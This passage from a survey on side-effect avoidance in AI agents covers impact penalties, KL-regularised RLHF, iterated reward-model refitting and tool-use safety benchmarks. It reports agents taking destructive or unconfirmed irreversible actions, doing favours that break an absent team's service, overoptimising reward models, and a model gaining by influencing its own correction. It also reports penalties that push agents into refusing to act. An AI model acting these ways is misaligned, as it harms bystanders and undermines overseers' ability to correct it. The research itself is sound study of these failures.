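CCO filters the actions of a trained model, whereas *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) builds the penalty into training. The agent receives a reward at the end of each attempt if it has completed the task. During the attempt, a program checks each action against fixed rules and subtracts a penalty for forbidden ones, such as destructively deleting files or phoning someone who has declined contact. The program also gives a small credit for required steps, such as verifying a customer's identity.

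An impact penalty suits a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With only an outcome reward, four failed attempts all score 0, and the model learns nothing from them. If two of the four also run a destructive command and each receives a penalty of 1, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1. The average is then −0.5, so training favours the two harmless attempts.

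In the same example, the penalty is the only signal while every attempt fails, so the easiest way to avoid it is to do nothing. When Li and Shi trained with a penalty and no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run. They call this the *inaction trap*, and it corresponds to the factory robot standing still when λ is too high.

Their most realistic test used TerminalBench, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. A small model, Qwen3-4B, produced these averages over five training runs:

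| | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs, but both versions solved so few tasks that the test can't show whether the penalty would make a competent agent less successful. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, Li and Shi report high success with almost no violations, but only when they combined the penalty with credits and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

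RLVP penalises only actions listed in its rules, so it does nothing about a harm that nobody wrote a rule for. It is closer to a specific penalty for breaking a vase than to an impact measure.

### Favours that harm an absent team

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, study side effects that arise when agents help each other. In their benchmark, FavorBench, two agents share a code repository, each with its own task and files. An agent that needs a change in one of the other's files has to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding after two warm-up tasks. The file's owner can still make the change, which the permissions allow but the intended workflow does not. Choudhury and colleagues call this a *favour*.

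On some tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, although a safe alternative always exists. Neither agent's objective includes that team. Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on these tasks caused harm, ranging from almost none for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to as much as 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The experimenters then tried to reduce the harm on 200 such tasks with GPT-6-Luna. One group of agents incurred a penalty for favours that hurt the absent team. Two others received automatic error reports after each round, which either named the recently edited files or identified the exact code that had caused the failure. Converted from percentages into counts, the results are:

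| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Safe | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Report naming edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Report naming the exact cause | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Agents also did favours on fewer tasks overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the share of requesters who completed their task fell by the same amount. But safe favours became more common, which suggests that agents replaced some harmful favours with safe ones.

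The error reports reduced harm about as well and led to more help overall. They resemble revision because the agents learn from damage that has already happened. Learning this way is acceptable when the next task offers a similar choice and the earlier damage can be repaired.

Like RLVP's rules, this penalty targets a harm that the experimenters had identified in advance, since they knew about the absent team and had tests for its service. A broader restriction can work without identifying the harm first. When Choudhury and colleagues instructed agents to edit only what their own task required, favours stopped completely, but the requesters could no longer finish their tasks. The strict impact limit had the same drawback in the content recommender, where it protected every unmentioned attribute and blocked useful trades as well.

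### Penalties for departing from a reference model

Developers of language models already combine a limit on change with a revisable objective when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy objective, and overoptimising it produces poor responses that score well.

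To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the language model from before this stage:

reward = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y given x) ÷ π_ref(y given x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The two π terms are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model assign to that response, and β plays the role of λ. If the current model assigns a response a probability of 10% and the reference model assigns it 1%, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. The average of this logarithm over the current model's responses is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

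For language models, the counterpart of humans revising an objective is *iterated RLHF*. After each round of training, developers collect judgements on the current model's responses, refit the reward model and train again.

### Whether refitting reduces overoptimisation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this loop for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their language model had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the "true" score exactly.

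In the first round, the true score collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original model. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

The best results came from keeping the judgements of all earlier rounds and restarting the language model from its original state each time. Models that continued from the previous round's version did not recover once they had overoptimised, even with a newer reward model. Restarting from a saved copy undoes everything the model learned in the last round, but physical damage, such as a wrecked machine, cannot be undone this way.

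Continuing from the last version also moves the reference. The penalty in each round measures only the distance from that round's starting point, so many small departures can add up to a large one. The stepwise baseline has a similar weakness because it leaves out the effects of the agent's earlier actions.

Refitting can also be slow. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracks a bias that RLHF amplifies, with GPT-4.1 ranking new responses in each round. Training increased the bias about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. The increase slowed in the fourth round but became much smaller only in the fifth, by which time response quality was also improving less.

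*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that refitting the reward model can make its errors worse. The language model produces the responses on which the next reward model trains. If the language model exploits an error in the current reward model, most of the new training data will be responses affected by that error, and the refitted reward model may keep or strengthen it. The paper's small-scale tests suggest that this is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want.

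Their remedy adds a term for how each response would shift the next reward model. If the current reward model overrates a response, accurate feedback will lower later scores for similar responses, and the term counts that future loss against the response now. Gauthier and colleagues report that an approximate version prevented the collapse in Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

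The remedy depends on accurate feedback. If a response misleads people into rating it too highly, the same term can become a bonus, because that feedback raises later scores. The model then gains by influencing its own correction. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues intended unriggable learning to rule this out.

These results support refitting with two precautions: keeping old judgements and restarting from a clean copy. They fall well short of the convergence in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where every revised proxy values its attributes correctly. The evidence also comes from small models, and the main positive result used a simulated judge that, unlike human judges, was never tired or inconsistent.

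### Unusual behaviour and effects on the world

A reference-model penalty measures how unusual a choice is, while an impact penalty measures what the choice changes. Suppose a reference version of the factory robot drives straight through the machine on 50% of trips, takes the detour on 49%, and takes it in reverse gear on 1%. A robot that always makes the same one of these choices has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1/p), where p is the reference version's probability of making that choice. The last column repeats the scaled AUP penalty for the first step.

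| Choice | Reference probability | KL divergence | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, wrecking the machine | 50% | 0.69 | 0.574 |
| Detour | 49% | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| Detour in reverse gear | 1% | 4.61 | 0.047 |

The KL penalty is slightly lower for wrecking the machine than for sparing it, and it is by far the highest for a harmless but odd choice. The AUP penalty distinguishes the choices by their consequences, but it requires a model of those consequences.

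*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines a penalty that lies between these two. The penalty compares how often the agent and a reference policy reach each situation, as well as which actions they choose there. The paper's clearest example is a simulated diabetes patient whose treatment policy earns a proxy reward for saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step makes nearly the same choices as the reference, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual situations picks up this difference, which barely affects a penalty on unusual actions.

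For the second kind of penalty, they prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The formula measures each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under that policy. χ² is based on the ratio of how often the new policy visits each combination of situation and action to how often the reference does. It equals the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. For example, a policy that visits half of the reference's situations twice as often, and the rest never, has a χ² of 1. For that policy, with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, but a proxy gain below 0.6 doesn't guarantee any true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide such a guarantee.

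In the glucose simulator, the reference policy had a true score of −72.6 (in thousands). The better penalty on actions did not improve on this, scoring −73.4, but the best penalty on situations reached −47.6. Training directly on the true reward gave −43.4. The experimenters used the true score to choose the strength of each penalty, as Krakovna and colleagues did in their 2018 gridworlds.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, both penalties are the same, because the reply is all that happens. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to differ once developers trained agents over long conversations or with tools, as Li and Shi now do.

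Even the effect of a penalty on unfamiliar situations depends heavily on the choice of reference, because harm that is common in the reference counts as normal. In FavorBench, agents without any intervention broke the absent team's service on about a third of the tasks. If those agents were the reference, a broken service would be a familiar situation, and the penalty would do little to prevent it.

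## What the agent's world model must get right

A penalty on effects requires predictions of those effects, and they come from the agent's *world model*, its representation of the state of the world and of what its actions would change. The model must represent whatever could come to harm, predict what an action would do to it, and predict what would have happened to it otherwise. The factory robot can go wrong on each point:

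- The model has no variable for the machine's condition. A wrecked machine and a working one are then the same state, so no auxiliary function can depend on the difference. If the charging pad is the only thing left to count, the scaled penalty for the first step is 0.9 ÷ 9 = 0.1 on both routes. The detour takes more steps and incurs more penalties, so no value of λ makes the robot choose it.
- The model includes the machine but predicts that it will slide aside unharmed. The penalty is again small, and the robot discovers the error only after the collision.
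- The model wrongly predicts that the machine is about to break down anyway. Its auxiliary value is then close to 0 with or without the robot, so wrecking it adds almost nothing to the penalty.

A larger λ corrects none of these errors, because it multiplies a penalty in which the machine hardly appears.

### A world that changes on its own

The convergence result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doesn't require the third kind of prediction, because only the agent changes anything in their model. A NeurIPS reviewer considered this the paper's main weakness. If a tree is growing and the proxy omits its height, an agent that must hold every unmentioned attribute constant has to keep cutting the tree, which is a case of interference. The reviewer concluded that the remedy applies only in a world where the agent is the sole source of change. The reviewer held this view after the rebuttal and added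 in the final review that the approach may not be a good idea even if it were easy to implement.

The natural fix is to let each unmentioned attribute, such as the tree's size, change as it would have if the agent had done nothing since the last revision.

Suppose the content recommender has reached (5, 1, 5, 7) on its first proxy, revenue plus diversity, and the human leaves that proxy in place for another interval. U is 18. During the interval, something outside the system starts to raise engagement or well-being. All resources are in use, so any rise must reduce revenue, diversity or both.

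| Outside change | Unmentioned attributes held constant | Unmentioned attributes follow their own course |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1, 5, 7), U = 18 | (5, 1, 5, 7), U = 18 |
| Engagement would rise from 1 to 3 | (5, 1, 5, 7), U = 18 | (4.58, 3, 4.58, 7), U = 19.2 |
| Well-being would rise from 7 to 8 | (5, 1, 5, 7), U = 18 | (4.18, 1, 4.18, 8), U = 17.4 |

Under the original rule, the agent cancels every outside change, so U stays at 18. This loses 1.2 when engagement would have improved. In the last row, cancelling happens to be better because well-being is already higher than in the best state, and the extra takes resources from attributes where they would do more good.

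That row also shows that the repair breaks the first step in the proof of Proposition 5, that U must converge because it never falls and has a maximum. Under the repair, U can fall from 18 to 17.4 while the agent follows every rule, so the limit described in the later steps may not exist.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the agent does at least as well on an accurate proxy as it would by stopping. In each interval, it then leaves people no worse off than if it had stopped. The rise in well-being would have used up resources even if the agent had stopped at the start of the interval. If those resources had all come from diversity, for example, U would have been 17.2. If the outside changes eventually end, the original proof applies from then on and the recommender can still reach 20. If they continue, the human and the agent keep correcting for the latest one.

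To write an accurate proxy, the human may also have to predict the attributes it leaves out. Proposition 2 builds the proxy from U by holding those attributes at their starting values. This does no harm in the recommender, where U is a plain sum and a change in one attribute doesn't affect what another is worth. But if the value of wealth depends on health, a proxy for wealth becomes inaccurate as health changes.

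### Measuring impact without a list of attributes

The repaired rule still requires a list of everything it protects. Relative reachability and AUP avoid this by measuring what the agent can still reach or achieve. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans give a common form for such measures:

d = the sum over x of w_x × f(V_x(baseline state) − V_x(current state))

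V_x is the value of a state according to value source x, w_x is the weight of that source, and f turns the difference into a penalty. In AUP, the sources are the auxiliary functions, the weights are equal, and f is the absolute value.

No attribute appears in this formula, but the agent calculates each V_x from its description of the state. If the description omits the machine, the values don't account for it either.

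A more detailed description can cause the opposite problem. Many real environments are chaotic, so a small action now leads to a very different state later. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty then becomes large for almost everything the agent does. The agent stands still at most values of λ, and at the few values low enough to let it act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. A powerful physics engine makes this worse because it lets the agent foresee more of the differences it causes.

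Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables, such as air pressure in one city, reduce this problem, but Lindner and colleagues see two difficulties with them. Coarse features, such as the weather on a particular day, can also be chaotic, and an advanced system may replace its features with finer ones to predict better. They conclude that the measure has to distinguish harmless differences, such as slightly different weather, from serious ones, such as a hurricane. This requires some judgement about value, which impact measures were partly meant to avoid.

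### Learned penalties in SafeLife

Chaos is a practical problem in SafeLife, a set of test environments that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The environments are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy cells. Cells next to the agent don't appear or die on their own, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by approaching it. *SafeLife 1.0* stated that reachability measures and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

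A year later, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The gridworlds in the first AUP paper had dozens of states, whereas SafeLife has billions, so nobody could calculate exact Q-values or assign a random reward to every state. They trained the penalty in three stages:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which becomes the only auxiliary reward.
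2. A second network spends a million steps learning the Q-values of that reward.
3. The agent trains on its task for 3.9 million steps with an AUP penalty based on the learned Q-values, while λ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The experimenters did not tell the agent that green cells mattered. To measure side effects, they compared the green cells at the end of each episode with those in a simulation of the same grid without the agent's interference. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same training method without a penalty.

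| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

Turner's thesis describes the method as scaling up without sacrificing performance on the intended task, which fits three of these four results. The results also varied between sets of environments. In further runs on the first task, the method with default settings earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half as many side effects as PPO.

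Another agent received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the second and third tasks, where little moves by itself, it caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. In the fourth, where yellow cells keep appearing, it wandered around and usually earned nothing. These results illustrate the reviewer's static-world objection, since comparison with the starting state worked reasonably well only in the tasks where the world changed little on its own.

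One auxiliary reward was enough, which is surprising because AUP needed about five in the small Options gridworld. Turner and his co-authors suspect that attainable values for different goals are closely related, as AUP assumes, so losing a pattern would change the attainable value for almost any single reward. However, this reward came from an autoencoder that had learned to summarise what varied on the screen, so it was not arbitrary. A version that replaced the autoencoder with a random projection of the screen cut side effects by 48% in the fourth task but did little in the others.

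The quality of the learned values seems to matter more than the number of rewards. Agents with more than two auxiliary rewards performed poorly, for reasons the paper leaves open. Compressing the screen into more numbers mostly led to more side effects, and the resulting rewards were harder to learn. At λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

Most of these tests used the same environments for training and evaluation. AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO when every episode took place in a new environment. But the penalty gives no protection while the agent is learning, because the agent explores at random before any penalty exists. That is acceptable in a simulation but could cause expensive damage in a factory.

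In a note added later to his post on *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner cautions against treating reward as a specification of the agent's goal. He now sees it as a signal that controls how training changes the network. On this view, a trained agent may spare the green cells without predicting any loss of attainable value, and it might not spare them in situations that training didn't cover.

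A learned penalty can also preserve the wrong thing. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, trained an agent in a small grid with a person trapped inside a vat. Smashing the vat frees the person but does irreversible damage. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat because it blocked the shortest route, and so freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With a side-effect penalty based on random rewards, the agent freed the person in only 0.3% of episodes, leaving the vat intact in the rest.

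The penalty alone measured what the agent could do later, which changed little when a person was trapped. Tong and colleagues then added a term that estimates the other person's situation from the agent's own experience of getting stuck in vats. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and the agent still mostly left the vats intact when nobody was trapped.

### What the agent cannot see, and what other people believe

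SafeLife left one condition untested. The paper notes that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in environments that the agent can observe only in part.

Suppose the factory robot cannot see past a stack of crates, and its model gives a probability p that the machine stands on the straight route. Going straight lowers the machine's expected auxiliary value by 10p, so the scaled penalty for the first step is (10p + 0.9) ÷ 19.

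| Probability that the machine is in the way | Penalty for going straight | Penalty for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 50% | 0.311 | 0.047 |
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.047 |

A lower penalty is reasonable if the machine is probably somewhere else. But if the robot assigns a 5% probability to the machine being in its path when it is almost certainly there, the robot will drive into it with hardly any penalty.

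Some effects exist only in people's minds. Suppose the robot moves a box of spare fuses from a shelf to a cupboard to clear its path. Relative reachability and AUP barely penalize the move because the robot can undo it at any time. But the technician still believes that the fuses are on the shelf and will lose time looking for them when a machine fails. Klassen and colleagues call changes to what others know or believe *epistemic side effects*.

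To penalise the robot for misleading the technician, designers could add an auxiliary function that measures how quickly she can find the fuses. The world model would then have to represent her beliefs as well as the position of the box. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) explains why this quickly becomes complicated. An action can change the world, what others know about it, and what they know about each other's knowledge. Most programs that plan with beliefs therefore restrict the problem, for example by limiting the levels of beliefs about beliefs. The paper adds that existing formal languages could not fully handle trust, dishonesty and deception.

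Penalising absolute differences in people's beliefs would be a mistake, because it would favour silence. A robot that reports a machine failure changes what people believe, while one that stays silent does not. The measure would have to separate beliefs that become false from beliefs that become true, so the model would need to represent both the belief and the fact.

These effects matter more as people rely on AI agents for information. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that safety depends on an agent's influence on what others know, whether or not the agent's own beliefs are justified. The dangers it lists include manipulation of individuals and a decline in critical human review of agents' output.

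### When doing nothing is dangerous

Even an accurate model leads the agent to choose badly if the baseline it predicts is a disaster, as it is for the driver on the winding road. Suppose one step without steering makes a crash unavoidable, and an auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every later step on which the car is intact, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The table shows the unscaled AUP penalty.

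| Action | Car's attainable value | Penalty if the baseline is doing nothing | Penalty if the baseline is braking safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the road | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Drive off the road | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When the baseline is doing nothing, AUP penalises the car for staying on the road. If AUP penalised only losses, it would no longer penalise staying on the road, but it still wouldn't penalise driving off it.

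A baseline that starts from the beginning of the episode doesn't solve this. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. They consider finding a safe baseline an open problem that must be solved before agents using such penalties can control cars or other systems that need constant steering.

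Software agents can face the same problem. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and not yet paid it into another, doing nothing leaves the money missing. A safe default would then be to finish or reverse the transfer, so the right baseline depends on what the agent has already done.

### Whether language-model agents foresee what their tools do

Language-model agents act by calling functions known as tools. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool has a declared effect. A tool can compute something, read data, change data in a way users can correct later, or do something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. A program replays each call to check whether the agent confirmed irreversible actions before taking them and whether it changed anything unrelated to the task.

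The system prompt required a small model, Qwen3-4B, to confirm before any irreversible action. In 498 tasks, the model still made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation, and it changed unrelated items in 10% of tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending or moving anything.

Training on correct examples removed these violations for the same kinds of task. The improvement carried over only partly to a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools, where Kovalenko and Redchych found that the model had tied its habit of asking for confirmation to particular tool names. Adding each tool's effect to its description and renaming some tools during training made the model ask only slightly more often in the shop.

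Larger models also have trouble when they can't see whether an action has worked. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Li (2026), who found that frontier agents repeated a write, such as a payment or a new booking, in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

Kovalenko and Redchych's *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) extends the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test in which models operate simulated services such as a file system and a trading account. The original test compares the final state with the correct one, so it doesn't penalize extra calls that leave the final state unchanged. It also doesn't check hidden parts of the state. If an agent moves to the wrong folder, for example, the test misses the mistake unless a later call exposes it.

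Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of the 128 functions in the simulators and compared the state before and after to find out what it does. Deciding whether a change was destructive required judgement. Two people and two language models labelled the functions, and their labels differed for cases such as overwriting a file, removing an empty directory and filing a support ticket. The final list includes every function that at least one of them labelled destructive.

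In 200 ordinary conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 17 destructive calls beyond those in the reference solution, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 24, and one small open model made 173. These calls often occurred when a model lacked the function it needed and used a destructive one instead. The totals depend heavily on the definition of a destructive call. Across all 800 conversations, Haiku's count is 201 with the final list and 70 with one human annotator's labels.

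The experimenters then added labels to the tool descriptions that stated whether a function only reads data, is destructive, or is safe to repeat. The labels did not measurably change the accuracy of any of the eight models. Haiku's extra destructive calls fell from 201 to 193, while Falcon3-7B's rose from 366 to 464. The experimenters did not tell the models to use the labels, so the test shows only that providing them was not enough to improve accuracy.

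These counts of what models did are indirect evidence of what they can foresee, because a model may predict that a call will delete a file and make the call anyway. Experimenters could test foresight directly by asking a model to predict the state after each call and comparing its prediction with the simulator's resulting state.

For software, developers can partly replace the agent's predictions by first running a proposed call in a copy of the system and comparing the copy's state before and after. Kovalenko and Redchych did much the same to label the functions. The copy shows exactly which files or records change, and if nothing else is acting on it, the comparison with doing nothing is also easy. But a copy of a mailbox can't show what people will do after they read a message the agent sends.

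## What humans must know to revise the objective well

Someone must still judge whether the predicted effects of an action are worth having. In the scheme that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove convergent, the human does this in three steps at each revision. They look at every state the world has passed through. They pick the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. Then they write a proxy that specifies the correct trade-off between those two attributes while everything else stays at its current level.

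### The objection about knowing the true utility

A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that nobody can rank attributes by sensitivity without knowing the true utility U, and that anyone who knew U could simply give it to the agent. The ranking also depends on the resource function C, which is hard to determine in a complex environment. The reviewer argued that much of the difficulty of writing objectives is that people don't know which attributes matter most to them. The objection was to revision alone, but it applies at least as strongly to revision combined with an impact measure, where the human also has to find the least sensitive attribute. The reviewer later wrote that the rebuttal had not really addressed these comments.

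People usually fail to write a complete objective because they don't know all of its terms. The model instead assumes that a proxy can mention only some of the attributes, so even a human who knows U can't send all of it. This is a weak explanation, because a computer can store an objective with a thousand terms.

People can compare small changes without having a complete objective. In an Imbue podcast interview (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*), Hadfield-Menell says that proxies people update quickly don't have to define what anyone wants in the long run, only to "provide local directions of improvement". Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also supports this, with a method that uses questions only about the parts of a reward function that matter most for choosing a good policy.

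The agent can also tell the human what they don't know about C. When the content recommender is at (1, 1, 7, 7), a small cut in diversity allows revenue to rise seven times as much. If the agent reports that rate, the human only has to decide whether 0.07 more revenue is worth 0.01 less diversity. They don't need a formula for C or U, but they do have to trust the reported rate.

However, this reply works better for small steps than for the combination. Under an exact impact limit, the agent can move a long way on a single proxy, as when it raises revenue from 1 to 5 in the first round, so the proxy has to be correct over that whole distance. A single exchange rate is enough in the recommender because one unit of any attribute is always worth one unit of any other, but in general the rate changes as the attributes change.

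A human who knows only the direction can ask for shorter steps. Suppose each revision lets revenue rise by at most 1, while diversity falls. The sum of revenue and diversity goes from 8 to 8.8, 9.4, 9.8 and 10, then drops to 9.7 on the fifth step, which the human reverses. The human never has to say how much diversity a unit of revenue is worth, but has to check the results five times to make a trade that an exact proxy completes in one round.

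### Which mistakes the scheme tolerates

Choosing the wrong pair of attributes mostly just wastes time, as Ramesh and colleagues' result for random pairs suggested. From (1, 1, 7, 7), four of the six possible pairs have unequal sensitivities, and trading one attribute in such a pair for the other at the correct rate raises their sum from 8 to 10. The other two pairs are already balanced, so choosing one of them wastes a round but loses no value. Choosing pairs at random also takes much less attention than searching for the best pair. Finding both the most and the least sensitive of a thousand attributes can take 1,498 comparisons, while finding the more sensitive of two random attributes takes one.

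Getting the exchange rate wrong can do real harm. The table shows revenue and diversity in the first round if the human gives revenue the wrong weight relative to diversity. The correct weight is 1.

| Weight on revenue | Revenue and diversity afterwards | True sum (8 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | (0.70, 7.04) | 7.7 |
| 1/7 | (1, 7) | 8 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 10 |
| 2 | (6.32, 3.16) | 9.5 |
| 7 | (7, 1) | 8 |
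| 10 | (7.04, 0.70) | 7.7 |

Any weight between 1/7 and 7 leads to a gain. The 7 comes from the starting state, where revenue is seven times as sensitive as diversity. If the human undervalues revenue by more than a factor of 7, the agent moves resources in the wrong direction. If the human overvalues revenue by more than a factor of 7, the agent moves resources in the right direction but so far that the gain is lost. The two factors are equal only because this example is symmetrical.

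The tolerance for error shrinks as the attributes approach balance. Suppose revenue is at 4.5 and diversity at 5.5, so revenue is only 1.22 times as sensitive as diversity. A perfect trade would now raise their sum by 0.05. A human who overvalues revenue twofold would lower the sum by 0.47, although the same mistake was minor in the first round.

If the human makes the same mistake in every round, the process converges to the state that is best according to the human's mistaken values. For example, if the human always values revenue at twice its true value, the recommender ends at (7.56, 3.78, 3.78, 3.78), where U is 18.9, still well above the starting value of 16. If the human values revenue at more than about four times its true value, the final state is worse than the first.

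People also answer inconsistently. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a common model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to β times its value, where β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 1, a person choosing between states with U at 16 and 18 picks the better one 88% of the time. If U is 19.97 and 19.99 instead, they pick the better one only 50.5% of the time.

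A rough ranking is good enough throughout, and a rough exchange rate is good enough at the start. Near the optimum, a human who knows the rates only roughly should stop revising once the remaining differences in sensitivity look smaller than the margin of error in those rates.

### Asking which features may change

Some methods don't require humans to give exchange rates. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into three sets. The agent may change *free* features and must never change *locked* ones. It doesn't know whether each *unknown* feature is free or locked, so it treats them all as locked until the user gives permission to change them.

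Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the agent first works out which questions could matter. A feature is relevant only if some combination of answers would lead the agent to change it. If no good route uses a certain door, the agent has no reason to ask about it.

The agent may then ask one question about at most k relevant features. Suppose the factory robot has a slow route that changes nothing. Crossing a carpet would save 6 minutes, opening a door would save 3, and opening the door and moving a box would save 8. The robot may ask about two features.

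| Question | Worst case | Minutes lost compared with the best question |
|---|---|---|
| Box and door | Only the carpet may change | 6 |
| Carpet and door | Only the box and door may change | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Carpet and box | Only the box and door may change | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door because asking about that pair has the smallest worst-case loss, the *minimax regret*. A greedy robot would ask about the box and the door because the fastest route needs both.

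Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,500 layouts of a simulated office, a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places. The algorithm always found a question with the smallest worst-case loss. A greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, and even random questions did well when it could ask about almost all of them. The algorithm's advantage was largest when each question could cover four carpets and ten carpets mattered.

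A badly chosen question wastes time but does not make the robot less safe, because the robot uses only the permissions it has received. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a 2020 paper by the same researchers, extends the approach to cases where the agent has no safe plan at first. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

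Yes-or-no permission suits a carpet that must stay clean, but not the recommender, where people accept losing some diversity but not all of it. If they declare diversity free to change and ask for more revenue, the agent moves from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7.07, 1, 0, 7), and U falls from 16 to 15.1. Zhang and colleagues discuss finer permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance or opening a door as long as the robot closes it again. Each refinement adds possible questions.

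### Treating the written objective as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires from people only the objective they have already written. According to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the agent treats that objective like a set of demonstrations and infers from it what the designers intended.

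Suppose the factory's designers wrote the objective "1 per box delivered" while testing the robot in a hall without machines. An objective that also valued machines would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't infer from the omission whether machines matter. A cautious robot could therefore avoid the first machine it encounters.

Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the inference doesn't scale to large, complex settings, as its inventors acknowledged, and that replacing the reward function of a system already in use requires extensive new testing. They think the method is better suited to side effects serious enough to justify suspending the system.

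### Learning a penalty from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues' own method leaves the task reward unchanged and learns a separate penalty for side effects. The agent collects feedback on some of its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for the rest, and plans again. The task has priority, but people set a *slack*, the amount of task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects. The factory robot would need a slack of two steps to take the detour around the machine.

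They compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | States how bad randomly chosen actions are | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | A rejection doesn't show how severe the harm is |
| Corrections | Watches the agent and replaces bad actions | Needs constant supervision |
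| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task acceptably | Gives no information about situations the person never enters |

The tests used two small simulated worlds. In one, a robot could dirty a rug by pushing a box over it. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. When the agent could avoid side effects altogether, it needed the fewest examples when it learned from corrections. Exact penalties and strict approval, which rejects every harmful action, reduced side effects considerably after 500 answers. More demonstrations did not always reduce side effects further, partly because the agent assumed that any action different from the person's was harmful. When some harm was unavoidable, strict approval did worse because the agent couldn't tell mild harm from severe harm.

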